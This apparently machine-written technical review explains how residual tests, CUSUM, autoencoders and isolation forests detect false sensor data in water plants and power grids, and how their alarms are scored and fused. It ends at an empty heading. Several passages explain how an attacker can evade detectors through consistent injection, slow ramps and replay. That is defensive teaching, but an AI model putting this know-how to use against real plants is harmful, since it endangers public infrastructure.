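# Layered anomaly detection for industrial control systems: combining residual tests, autoencoders and isolation forests against stealthy attacks

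## Industrial control data, stealthy attacks and how detectors are judged

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers and networks that runs a physical process such as a power grid, a water plant or a factory line. Sensors measure the process, controllers turn the measurements into commands for pumps, valves and breakers, and operators supervise from a control room. An anomaly detector is a program that reads the same data, gives each reading or time window an anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. More unusual data normally gets a higher score. An attacker who knows how the detector works can craft false readings that keep the score below the threshold.

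One response is layering, in which operators run several different detectors on the same process and combine their outputs, hoping that data shaped to pass one detector will trip another. The layers can include residual tests, which compare readings with a model of the process; autoencoders, neural networks that compress and rebuild readings; and isolation forests, ensembles of random trees that score a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. Detecting attacks has some urgency, since the FBI warned on 5 December 2026 that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

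### One tank and one small grid

The most widely used test plant in this field is SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, which Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) described in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*. Its first stage is a tank of raw water. A flow meter measures the inflow, a level sensor measures the water level, a motorised valve opens or shuts the inlet, and a pump moves water to the next stage. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, reads the two sensors and commands the valve and the pump. A database called the historian logs everything once a second. A detector therefore receives four columns of numbers for the tank, and their values constrain one another. For example, when the valve is open and the pump is off, the level must rise at a rate set by the inflow.

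A grid has the same kind of redundancy. Suppose two lines carry 30 and 20 megawatts, without losses, into a substation that supplies a town drawing 50. Any two of these numbers fix the third, so three meters give the control centre one more measurement than it needs. State estimation uses this surplus to find the grid condition that best fits all the readings. The residual is the measured value minus the value the model predicts or estimates. If the meter on the first line shows 40, no set of flows fits all three readings and the residuals grow. Commands that depend on this estimate open and close breakers or change generator output.

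### Where the data can go wrong

An attacker can interfere at the sensor, in the controller, on the network between them, or in the control room. A false reading inserted between the sensor and controller misleads the control logic and everyone downstream. If the reading is altered on its way to the control room instead, the controller still receives the true value, but the operators and any detector that reads the historian are misled. In one SWaT experiment, Goh and colleagues fed a controller a falsely high tank level for seven minutes. The controller kept the outlet pump running, and the real level fell below its low mark.

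In August 2026, five US agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which describes attackers using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against controllers in manufacturing, energy, water and other sectors. The agencies judged the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Abshari and Sridhar, 2025) cites earlier disruptive attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities (Stuxnet, 2010) and Ukraine's power grid (2015).

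False data come in several forms. In a crude attack, a reading jumps, such as from half full to overflowing within a second. In a replay, the attacker plays back old normal readings while the process does something else. A slow ramp shifts a reading in steps small enough to pass for sensor noise until the total error is large. Consistent false data injection changes several readings together so that they still agree under the physical model. For example, the first line shows 40 megawatts and the town 60, which a real grid could have produced, so the residual does not change.

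A stealthy attack is a manipulation designed to keep a particular detector's output below its threshold, so an attack that is stealthy against one detector may be caught by another. For example, a replayed tank level passes any check on the permitted range of levels, but it may contradict the reading from the flow meter next to it.

An adaptive attacker is one who knows or learns something about the detector and adjusts the attack to it. To say how strong such an attacker is, one has to fix three things:

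- **Knowledge** may stop at a recording of normal data, or extend to the detector's fitted model and its exact threshold.
- **Access** covers which readings the attacker can observe and which ones the attacker can change, from one sensor to every meter in a region.
- **Goal** is the physical result, such as an overflowing tank or a damaged pump, and sometimes the time for which the attack has to stay hidden.

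Without these, a claim that a detector "catches stealthy attacks" means little. Goh and colleagues defined the SWaT attacks by the attacker's intent, the points of attack and the start and end states of the plant, and assumed that the attacker already had access. Their definition does not include a detector, so a detector that does well on the SWaT recording has detected attacks by people who were not trying to evade it.

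### Why detectors learn from normal operation

Examples of attacks are scarce and plants differ, so it is hard to train a classifier to tell attacks from normal operation. Normal data are abundant, as Wolsing, Kus and colleagues note in *One IDS is not Enough!*, because any plant can record them during regular operation.

The second reason is that a classifier may learn little beyond the attacks in its training set. Published classifiers for industrial networks had reached detection rates above 99%, but their developers had trained and tested them on the same types of attack. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) left one type out of the training data at a time and then tested on it. For some types the detection rate dropped to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

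Most detectors in this field learn from a normal reference, a record of normal operation that engineers use to fit both the model and the threshold. These detectors raise false alarms because anything unfamiliar scores high, even if it is harmless, and because the reference goes out of date when normal operation changes (drift). Wolsing and colleagues stress that an operator has to investigate each alarm, that attacks are rare, and that people who see mostly false alarms begin to ignore alarms.

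### The test material

The SWaT dataset covers 51 sensors and actuators over eleven days, seven of them normal and four with attacks. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, each lasting between a few minutes and an hour, and 26 of them targeted a single point in the plant. The university that owns the testbed lists 41 attacks on its page *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university, has 123 sensors and actuators, with fourteen normal days and two days with attacks. Wolsing and colleagues count 14 attacks in WADI, while the university's page *Water Distribution (WaDi)* lists 15. Because these totals differ, comparisons of "attacks found" across papers need to account for the total each paper uses.

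Both recordings have flaws. SWaT started with empty tanks, which took five to six hours to fill, so the first hours of "normal" data show the plant starting up. WADI was unstable for parts of its run, and in 2019 the university released a second version without the affected readings. The labels are also imprecise. After one SWaT attack on the first tank, the readings took nearly two hours to settle, so a detector that kept its alarm on during that time would have those alarms counted as false, even though the disturbance was real.

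HAI comes from a testbed that couples real control equipment to a simulation of power generation. BATADAL is a simulated town water network made for a competition among attack-detection methods. The IEEE 14-bus and 118-bus systems are standard computer models of transmission grids, where a bus is a node at which lines, generators or loads meet. These models contain no recorded attacks, so researchers simulate the power flows and add the false data themselves. This lets them test consistent injection exactly, but they also choose the strength of the attack and the noise that masks it.

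### Counting hits and false alarms

The simplest scoring treats every reading as a separate case. The detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of attacked readings that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings that do. Precision is the share of alarms that fall on attacked readings, and F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number between 0 and 1:

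F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The meaning of a false-alarm rate depends on its unit. On data logged once a second, a rate of 1% means 864 seconds of false alarm a day. Precision and F1 also depend on how common attacks are. Attacked readings make up about 12% of the SWaT test data and 6% of WADI's, far more than any working plant should expect, so precision measured on a testbed is higher than the same detector would achieve in a plant.

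F1 also depends on the threshold. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, by Kim, Choi and colleagues, observes that many studies choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test data. An operator can't do this before an attack has happened. AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A plant still needs a threshold to raise alarms, however. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, found that better ranking did not ensure that a threshold fitted on normal data kept its intended false-alarm rate on later data.

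Scoring by individual readings also gives more weight to long attacks. A detector that catches a one-hour attack but misses five two-minute attacks detects 86% of the attack readings but only one in six attacks. Wolsing and colleagues therefore count the attacks detected and the continuous alarms that overlap no attack. However, an alarm that never switched off would score perfectly on both counts, because it would be a single continuous alarm overlapping every attack.

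Time-aware scores fix that problem by measuring how well alarms and attacks coincide. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) sets out a version in which precision and recall each have two parts. The first credits a detection only if the alarm and attack overlap by a set minimum, and the second measures how much of them overlaps. Wolsing and colleagues use a refinement of this idea. A simpler compromise, the composite F-score in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), combines the share of attacks found with precision calculated over individual readings.

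Which detector ranks first depends on which of these measures is used. Wolsing and colleagues ran eight detectors on SWaT and judged them by five measures, and no detector came first on more than one.

### Point adjustment

For years, much of the literature used a more generous rule called point adjustment, which credits a detector with every reading of an attack if it raises an alarm on any one of them. There is a practical case for this rule. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022), a paper on a two-stage autoencoder, argues that catching the event is what matters to a plant, and that the number of times the score crossed the threshold matters little.

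The argument is partly reasonable, but the arithmetic is badly flawed. For example, a 10,000-second recording might contain one attack lasting 500 seconds. A "detector" that ignores the data and raises an alarm on 1% of seconds at random would produce an average of 100 alarms, 5 during the attack and 95 outside it.

| Scoring | Attacked seconds credited | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
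| By the reading | 5 of 500 | 95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| After point adjustment | 500 of 500 | 95 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

With a 1% chance of an alarm each second, the chance that all 500 seconds of the attack pass without one is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. Point adjustment increases the number of hits without changing the number of false alarms, and a longer attack makes this increase both more likely and larger. Kim and colleagues derived this in general form and noted that attacks in the common benchmarks run from about 100 to 5,000 readings.

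On the real recordings, random scores with point adjustment reached an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, higher than all seven published detectors in the comparison. Without point adjustment, the F1 scores fell to 0.216 and 0.109, almost exactly those of an alarm that is always on.

Kim and colleagues report a second result in the same paper that is less well known but more troubling for layering. They used the size of the raw input as the anomaly score, with no model. Without point adjustment, this gave an F1 of 0.781 on SWaT and 0.353 on WADI, where only one of the seven trained detectors did better. A high F1 on SWaT is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned anything about how the plant works.

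Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, which credits the whole attack only if alarms cover more than a chosen percentage of it. Other researchers have adopted different replacement scores. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested a dozen scores with detectors of no skill on six benchmarks, none of them a water testbed. The replacement scores did not rate these detectors highly when each was run once. They were less reliable when Lyu kept only the best of several random runs, a common practice in machine learning. On an archive of 250 recordings, the best of about ten random runs came within 10% of the best real detector's AUC on a quarter of the recordings. Picking the best run mostly failed to make random detectors look competitive on scores built on precision and recall.

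The recordings in that archive typically contain one short anomaly, covering about 0.3% of the readings, so the AUC of a random score can vary widely around 0.5. SWaT contains dozens of attacks, so chance should affect its results less, but readers cannot judge how much less when a study reports its best run without saying how many runs it made.

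## How residual tests, autoencoders and isolation forests raise an alarm

A residual test compares a reading with a physical model that engineers supply, an autoencoder with a model it has learned from normal data, and an isolation forest with random samples of normal readings.

### Residual tests on one set of readings

Suppose a control centre has *m* readings and wants to know *n* quantities that describe the condition of the grid, with *m* larger than *n*. The linear version of the model is

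z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x the list of unknown quantities (the state), H a table of coefficients that follow from the wiring of the grid, and e the meter noise. Power flow in a real alternating-current grid is not linear, so control centres put a nonlinear function h(x) in place of Hx and solve it by repeated linear approximation. The alarm rule stays the same.

Because of the noise, no x fits every reading exactly. Weighted least squares picks the x for which the squared residuals, each divided by the noise variance of its meter, have the smallest sum, so that accurate meters count for more than noisy ones. In the linear model the answer is a single formula, with R as the table of noise variances:

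x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z

The residuals are r = z − Hx̂, and the test statistic is the sum that least squares has just minimised:

J = r₁²/σ₁² + r₂²/σ₂² + … + rₘ²/σₘ²

If the noise is Gaussian and nobody has altered the readings, J follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026, *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*). Its average is then *m* − *n*, because fitting *n* unknowns absorbs part of the noise. The operator chooses a false-alarm probability and uses the chi-square distribution to find the matching threshold.

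For example, a grid might have one unknown flow x and three meters. The first two meters measure x directly and the third measures the total of two identical lines, 2x, so H = (1, 1, 2). Each meter has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate of x is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6. With three readings and one unknown, there are two degrees of freedom, so J stays below 5.99 in 95% of cases when the readings are unaltered.

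| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | J | Largest normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1, 9.9, 20.0 (unaltered) | 10.00 | 0.10, −0.10, 0.00 | 2 | 1.1 (first and second meters) |
| 11.1, 9.9, 20.0 (first meter raised by 1) | 10.17 | 0.93, −0.27, −0.33 | 105 | 10.2 (first meter) |
| 10.1, 9.9, 21.0 (third meter raised by 1) | 10.33 | −0.23, −0.43, 0.33 | 35 | 5.8 (third meter) |

Raising the first meter's reading by 1 increases J from 2 to about 105, far above the threshold. The false reading also pulls the estimate up to 10.17, so the two correct meters also have large residuals, and J alone doesn't identify the faulty one. The largest-normalised-residual test is used to identify it. This test divides each residual by its standard deviation in normal operation and raises an alarm if the largest result is too big.

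The last row of the table shows why the division matters. The third meter has the largest coefficient, so the estimate follows it more closely and its residual normally varies less (a standard deviation of 0.058, against 0.091 for the other two). When the third meter is wrong, the second meter has the largest raw residual, even though it is working correctly. After normalisation, the third meter has the largest residual.

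A 95% threshold is a poor choice for data that arrive once a second, since it would give a false alarm every twenty seconds on average. With two degrees of freedom, the chance that J exceeds a value *t* when the data are unaltered is e^(−t/2), so one false alarm a day requires a threshold of about 22.7. The higher threshold also lets larger falsifications go undetected. With the noise in the first row of the table, the first meter can read 0.39 too high before J passes 22.7, compared with 0.13 for the 95% threshold of 5.99.

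Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the test geometrically. Up to a scaling for meter noise, J is the squared distance between the readings and the set of readings that the physics allows. In the example, that set is the line of points (x, x, 2x). J rises when the readings move away from this line but does not change when they move along it. Operators want this because demand changes all day, and a rise in x from 10 to 12 should not raise an alarm. But it also means that a physically consistent injection leaves J unchanged.

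The test also lets through readings that fit the model suspiciously well, because it raises an alarm only when J is too large. Liu and colleagues add a lower limit on J, since false readings generated by a neural network can contain less noise than real meter readings.

### CUSUM and small errors that last

The grid test uses one set of simultaneous readings. In a tank, much of the useful information lies in how the readings change, so the model has to predict the next reading. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for this, makes the prediction by adding the expected inflow to its current estimate of the level and subtracting the expected outflow. When the reading arrives, the filter corrects its estimate by a fixed multiple of the residual.

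In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) combine the residuals of all *m* sensors at step *k* into one distance:

z_k = r_kᵀΣ⁻¹r_k

Here Σ is the covariance of the residuals in normal operation, meaning how much each one varies and how they vary together. The letter z no longer has its earlier meaning, and z_k is now a single number, the counterpart of J. Its average in normal operation is *m* instead of *m* − *n*, because the filter predicts each reading before receiving it and cannot adjust the prediction to fit.

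A chi-square test compares each z_k with a threshold and keeps no record of earlier ones. CUSUM, the cumulative sum test, carries one number forward:

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + z_k − b)

The test raises an alarm when S_k passes a threshold τ, then resets S_k to zero. At every step, it subtracts a constant b, called the bias, to allow for normal noise. Because S_k can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't offset later deviations.

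Suppose a plant has three sensors, so that z_k averages 3 in normal operation, and a small false reading holds it at 6. The chi-square test never raises an alarm, because its 95% threshold is 7.81. With b = 4 and τ = 20, the CUSUM total grows by 2 at each step and passes τ at the eleventh step. With b = 7, the total stays at zero. With b = 2.5, it grows by about 0.5 per step even on unaltered data and raises a false alarm after about forty steps.

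Murguia and Ruths prove that *b* > *m* prevents this steady climb for any threshold τ. The test is most sensitive when *b* is just above *m*, but then a slightly wrong estimate of the normal noise can start the climb again. A larger *b* hides small errors. Once *b* is fixed, the desired false-alarm rate determines τ. That rate is one divided by the average number of steps between false alarms. CUSUM has no exact formula for this average, so Murguia and Ruths approximate it by dividing the range from 0 to τ into small cells and calculating the chance of moving from each cell to every other. They then adjust τ until they get the average they want.

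CUSUM therefore responds to small but persistent errors. It misses errors that keep z_k below b, and it depends on the quality of the prediction. The filter corrects its estimate using the readings it receives, so a slow enough ramp in those readings can shift the estimate with it and keep the residual small.

Both tests need little computation, and a grid control centre already computes the residuals as part of state estimation. Building the model takes more work, particularly in a plant where nobody has written one down.

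### Autoencoders

Writing accurate equations for a treatment plant's tanks, pumps, chemical dosing and control logic takes detailed knowledge of that particular plant. In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks and PCA*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) give this as a reason to learn the relationships from recorded data instead.

In an autoencoder, the encoder turns the readings into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the readings from that list. The middle layer, which holds this list, is too narrow to copy every reading, so the network can rebuild them accurately only by using regularities in the data. If inflow, valve position and pump speed always change together, one number may be enough to rebuild all three.

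During training, a program adjusts the weights of the network to make the squared reconstruction error as small as possible, averaged over the normal data:

‖z − Dec(Enc(z))‖²

After training, the same quantity becomes the anomaly score of a new reading. To set the threshold, engineers can run the network on normal data held out of training and choose, say, the value that 99.9% of those rows stay below. Rows from the training set would give too low a threshold, because the network has already adapted to their noise. The columns need a common scale before training, or a tank level in millimetres would outweigh a chemical concentration in the sum.

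The simplest autoencoder, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, amounts to principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method that finds the directions in which data vary most and discards the rest. A linear network with *k* hidden units can only produce outputs that lie in a flat *k*-dimensional subspace. Its error is smallest when that subspace lies as close as possible to the data overall and the network outputs the point in it nearest to each reading. PCA finds the same subspace. Plaut (2018) notes in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* that the network's weights span the same subspace as the principal components but need not equal them. This difference does not matter for anomaly detection because the reconstruction is the same.

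Suppose demand varies between 5 and 15 over a day, and we train a linear autoencoder with one middle unit on unaltered readings from the three meters. These readings scatter around the line (x, x, 2x), so the network learns this direction. Given the altered readings (11.1, 9.9, 20.0), it outputs about (10.17, 10.17, 20.33), which is what least squares gave. Its squared error is 1.05, or J multiplied by the noise variance of 0.01, so the network reproduces the residual test without being given H.

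Xiao and Weng note the same equivalence with PCA for linear grid models. They group autoencoder detectors with residual tests because both measure how far readings lie from a set of consistent ones. An operator who layers such an autoencoder on a residual test therefore gets nearly the same score twice.

Nonlinear autoencoders can learn relationships that linear ones miss. A linear autoencoder depends only on the covariance of the data, as *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) proves for a single middle unit, so it misses any relationship that doesn't show up in the covariance. For example, losses on a power line grow with the square of the flow and are the same in both directions. If power flows equally often each way, flow and loss are uncorrelated, even though the flow determines the loss. A network with nonlinear layers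 can learn this relationship and produce a high error when the loss doesn't match the flow.

A reading can be anomalous even when its reconstruction error is low. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies that lie far from all normal data. In the linear case, readings of (100, 100, 200) are far beyond any demand in the training data, but their reconstruction error is zero because they lie on the line. Bouman and Heskes find similar failures in nonlinear autoencoders, on both tabular and image data. Checking each sensor against its permitted range would catch the linear example, and many plants already do this.

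A forecasting network predicts the next readings from the preceding minutes, rather than rebuilding readings it has already received as an autoencoder does. Its anomaly score is the gap between prediction and measurement. This is a residual like the Kalman filter's, but with a learned model in place of equations. Kravchik and Shabtai use one-dimensional convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the time axis and so detect the same pattern whenever it occurs.

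Both kinds of network need training data that cover every operating state the plant will later show and the transitions between those states. Both have the advantage that their error splits into one part per sensor, so an operator can see which readings contribute most to an alarm. An isolation forest gives only a single path length, with no breakdown by sensor.

### Isolation forests

Most detectors first describe normal data and then look for readings that don't fit the description. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed instead to measure how easily random splits of the data separate a reading from the others. Unusual readings are few and differ from the rest, so a few splits should be enough to isolate them.

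*Hybrid Isolation Forest* (Marteau, Soheily-Khah and Béchet, 2017) reproduces the isolation forest algorithm in full. To build one tree, a program draws a random sample of the normal rows, often 256. It picks a random column and a random cut between that column's smallest and largest values, then divides the rows into those below the cut and those above it. It splits each part in the same way until the part contains a single row or the tree reaches a height limit, which is 8 levels for 256 rows. A forest consists of a hundred or more such trees, each built from its own sample.

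A new reading passes down every tree, going left or right at each cut according to its value. Its path length *h* is the number of cuts it meets. If it ends up in a part that still contains several training rows, the program adds the average number of further cuts that separating them would take. The score is

s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n))

where E[h] is the average path length over all trees, n is the number of rows in each tree's sample, and c(n) is a typical path length for a sample of that size:

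c(n) = 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n−1)) − 2(n−1)/n

The formula for c(n) comes from binary search trees, a structure for storing sorted data. It is the average length of a search for an item that isn't there, and *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024) explains that it carries over because an isolation tree has the same structure. For n = 256, c is about 10.2. A reading with an average path of 4 therefore scores about 0.76, and one with a path of 10.2 scores 0.5. (A path can exceed the height limit of 8 because of the added cuts. A reading that reaches level 8 together with ten training rows gets 3.9 more, and scores 0.45.)

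Why random cuts work is clearest in a single column. A cut is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one, in proportion to the width. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, used this to derive the exact average path, leaving out the height limit. For readings x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the path of xᵢ is the sum of two parts:

- **Cuts on its left:** the sum of (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) for j from 2 to i.
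- **Cuts on its right:** the sum of (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ) for j from i + 1 to n.

For the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30, an isolation forest takes an average of 1.16 random splits to isolate the outlier at 30 and 3.44 to isolate the reading of 12.

In the formula, each side of a reading that has neighbours adds at least one cut, so a reading at the edge can have a path length close to 1, but one in the middle always has a path length of at least 2. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the forest is less sensitive to anomalies in the middle of the data than a detector that measures the distance to the nearest neighbours.

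The problem is worse in industrial detection, because engineers build the forest from normal data and the sample doesn't contain the anomaly. Zheng and colleagues show that a new reading between two training readings gets a path length interpolated between theirs. Suppose a tank's level is normally either low (10, 11, 12) or high (28, 29, 30). A level of 20, which never occurs in normal operation, gets a path length of 2.61, the same as 12 and 28. The normal level of 10 has a path length of 2.49, so it scores as slightly more unusual than 20. Every cut also lies inside the range of the training data, so a level of 60 follows the same path as the normal level of 30 and gets the same score.

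Marteau and colleagues showed this blind spot in two dimensions. They spread 1,000 normal points evenly over a ring and built a forest of 512 trees from them. The forest reached an AUC of 0.925 for anomalies at the outer edge of the ring, but only 0.441, a little worse than guessing, for anomalies in the empty centre. Their remedy adds a second score, which is the distance from a reading to the centre of the training points in the same leaf of the tree.

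Like the artificial ring, plants and grids produce data in which each column looks ordinary but the combination is impossible. The altered readings (11.1, 9.9, 20.0) are an example. If demand ranges from 5 to 15, all three values are common, and a forest that cuts one column at a time has little to separate them by. It is likely to give higher scores to normal readings from the hours of lowest and highest demand. Even in 256 evenly spaced readings, the formula gives the two end points a score of 0.66 and the middle ones 0.48. A score of 0.66 therefore means little by itself, and the threshold has to come from the plant's own normal data.

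An isolation forest responds best to rare values in one or a few columns, such as a dosing rate far above its usual level. It needs only a table of normal rows and no physical model. The columns don't need scaling, because rescaling a column rescales its cuts too. Later variants address some of the weaknesses. *RIFT* (2026) mentions Extended Isolation Forest, which changes how the cuts divide the data, and versions for data that arrive continuously.

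### Single rows, windows and running costs

An isolation forest and a basic autoencoder both score one row at a time, so shuffling the rows of a day's recording would not change any row's score. Suppose a tank's inlet valve is open, its outlet pump is off, and its level reads 600 millimetres. A moment later, the valve and pump are unchanged but the level reads 598. Each row is normal on its own, but the level should be rising, so the drop implies a leak or a false reading. A detector that scores rows separately cannot detect that drop.

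The usual solution is to join consecutive rows into a window and score it as one longer row. Kravchik and Shabtai do this with both PCA and autoencoders, because PCA on single rows can find contradictions between sensors but is weaker on the timing of any one sensor. Their autoencoder also detected attacks much better when they scored the reconstruction of the whole window instead of only its predicted part.

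Windows help an isolation forest less. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of SWaT with 44 columns per row, so a window of 30 rows has 1,320. A path with at most 8 random cuts has about a 17% chance of using any particular one of 44 columns, but only a 0.6% chance with 1,320, so an anomaly confined to a few values would leave most trees unaffected. Engineers can instead add a few chosen columns, such as the change in tank level over the last minute, which give the forest some information about time order and barely lower the chance that a path uses any particular column.

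Windows also delay the alarm, because a short attack may fill only a small part of the window at first. They can prolong it too, because the attack's readings stay in the window for a while after the attack ends.

Ozbek and colleagues measured training times on the SWaT data. On ordinary processors, PCA took 1.5 seconds and an isolation forest of 100 trees took 4.5 seconds. With a graphics processor as well, an autoencoder for single rows took 117 seconds and a recurrent one, which processes windows of 30 rows in order, took 140 seconds. Choosing the networks' designs beforehand took more effort than training them. The team tried 426 configurations of the single-row autoencoder and 216 of the recurrent one, but ran the forest on default or nearly default settings.

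Scoring takes little computation by comparison. A forest of 100 trees with 8 levels needs at most 800 comparisons per row. The single-row autoencoder, with encoder layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, needs roughly 100,000 multiplications if the decoder mirrors the encoder. At one row a second, an ordinary computer can run all of these detectors at once, so computing power is seldom a reason to leave one out.

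## How detectors are combined, and what that does to misses and false alarms

An operator who runs a residual test, an autoencoder and an isolation forest together gets three scores every second and needs a fusion rule to turn them into one decision. If each detector raises a false alarm on 5% of normal readings, independently of the others, the combined false-alarm rate can range from 0.01% to 14.3%, depending on the rule.

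### Votes, combined scores and second models

The simplest rules count alarms. Under "any", one detector's alarm is enough. Under "all", every detector has to be in alarm, and a k-of-n rule requires at least *k* of them. Wolsing and colleagues write these rules as one weighted vote, which raises a combined alarm when

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ t

Here vᵢ is 1 if detector *i* raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. With every weight set to 1, t = 1 gives "any", t = n gives "all" and t = k gives k-of-n. Unequal weights allow other rules. If the residual test has a weight of 2 and the autoencoder and forest have 1 each, then with t = 2 the combined system raises an alarm when the residual test does or when both of the others do.

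A vote ignores how far each score lies from its threshold, so three scores just below their thresholds raise no alarm. Combining the scores themselves keeps this information. *FIRED* (2022), a paper on diagnosing performance problems in cloud software, lists the maximum, the average and the weighted average as ways to do this. The maximum passes a threshold exactly when at least one score does, so it is equivalent to the "any" rule with a common threshold. With the average, several moderately high scores can together raise an alarm, but two ordinary scores can dilute a very high one. The average also gives a poor detector as much influence as a good one, so some designs add weights.

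In stacking, engineers train a second model to combine the detectors' outputs, using examples labelled as normal or attack. The model might learn that an alarm from the isolation forest means little unless the autoencoder's error is also raised. As with thresholds, the examples must come from data that the detectors did not train on, because detectors give unusually low anomaly scores to their training data.

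Stacking also needs recorded attacks for training, so, like a classifier, it is weak against kinds of attack missing from that data. Wolsing and colleagues trained the second model on attacks from one testbed and used it on another.

Series designs pass the output of one model to the next. In the earlier three-meter example, an isolation forest could not easily isolate the altered row from the raw readings, because each altered reading was ordinary by itself. But the first meter's residual was about ten times its normal standard deviation, so a forest built on residuals or reconstruction errors would isolate that row quickly. Such a forest cannot detect anything that leaves the errors unchanged, so a consistent false data injection that evades the first model also evades the forest. Adding some of the original columns to the forest's input reduces this dependence on the first model.

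Running complete detectors in series is equivalent to combining them by vote. If the second detector examines only the readings that the first one flagged, both must flag a reading to raise an alarm, which is the "all" rule. If it examines only the readings that the first one passed, either detector can raise an alarm, which is the "any" rule, with less computation than running both on every reading.

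### Putting scores on one scale

In the three-meter example, the chi-square statistic J averages 2 in normal operation and reached 105 when one meter was wrong, while an isolation forest's score never exceeds 1. If an operator averages the raw scores, J almost entirely determines the result. *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (2020) warns more generally that an average or maximum of raw scores favours whichever model produces larger numbers.

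A common remedy is the z-score, which *DCSO* (2019), a method for combining outlier detectors, applies before any other step:

Z = (s − μ)/σ

Here s is the raw score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that detector's scores. For an industrial detector, engineers would take both from normal operation. This gives every detector's scores the same mean and standard deviation, but high scores can still be much more common in one detector than in another. With two degrees of freedom, J has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so a z-score of 4 corresponds to J = 10. Unaltered readings exceed that value with probability e^(−5), which is about 580 times a day at one reading a second. A Gaussian score would exceed a z-score of 4 fewer than three times a day. If an operator applied one threshold to the larger of the two z-scores, nearly all the false alarms would come from J.

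Engineers avoid this problem by replacing each score with a tail probability, the share of held-out normal readings that score at least as high. A value of 0.001 then means the same thing for every detector. With a similar aim, Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*, convert scores to values between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability of being an outlier, and show that this improves ensembles.

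Tail probabilities are least reliable for the highest scores, which matter most. Every score above the highest one in the held-out data gets a tail probability of 0, no matter how far above it is. Estimating a threshold that gives one false alarm a day also requires many days of normal data. A cruder alternative is to divide each score by its detector's threshold, so that every detector raises an alarm at 1.

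*Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (2026) updates its z-scores as data arrive, using either the whole history or a recent window. It then combines the detectors using a plain average, an average over a subset chosen to be as different from each other as possible, or weights based on how well each detector agrees with the others about the most anomalous cases. Weighting by agreement is risky for catching stealthy attacks, because if only the residual test responds to a certain kind of attack, its disagreement with the others lowers its weight.

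### Lining up alarms in time

Detectors often respond to the same attack at different times. A chi-square test can raise an alarm as soon as a reading jumps, while CUSUM and detectors that score windows often respond later. A two-of-three rule that compares alarms second by second can therefore miss an attack that all three detectors caught.

Wolsing and colleagues adjusted the alarms of individual detectors before combining them by vote. They added a minute to each alarm from two detectors, one that checks permitted ranges and one that looks for steep changes. For a detector that checks learned rules about the plant, they kept only alarms lasting more than ten seconds, because its false alarms were usually brief. This reduced its false alarms on SWaT from 217 to 10, but also reduced the attacks it detected from 30 to 13. They suspect some of the lost detections were random alarms that happened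 to occur during an attack.

Extending alarms also makes false alarms longer, and so more likely to overlap. Suppose each of three detectors raises one brief false alarm an hour at random. Two of these alarms would fall in the same second about once every 50 days. If the operator holds every alarm for a minute, two would overlap about 2.4 times a day, still far fewer than the 72 false alarms a day that the "any" rule would produce.

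### The arithmetic of misses and false alarms

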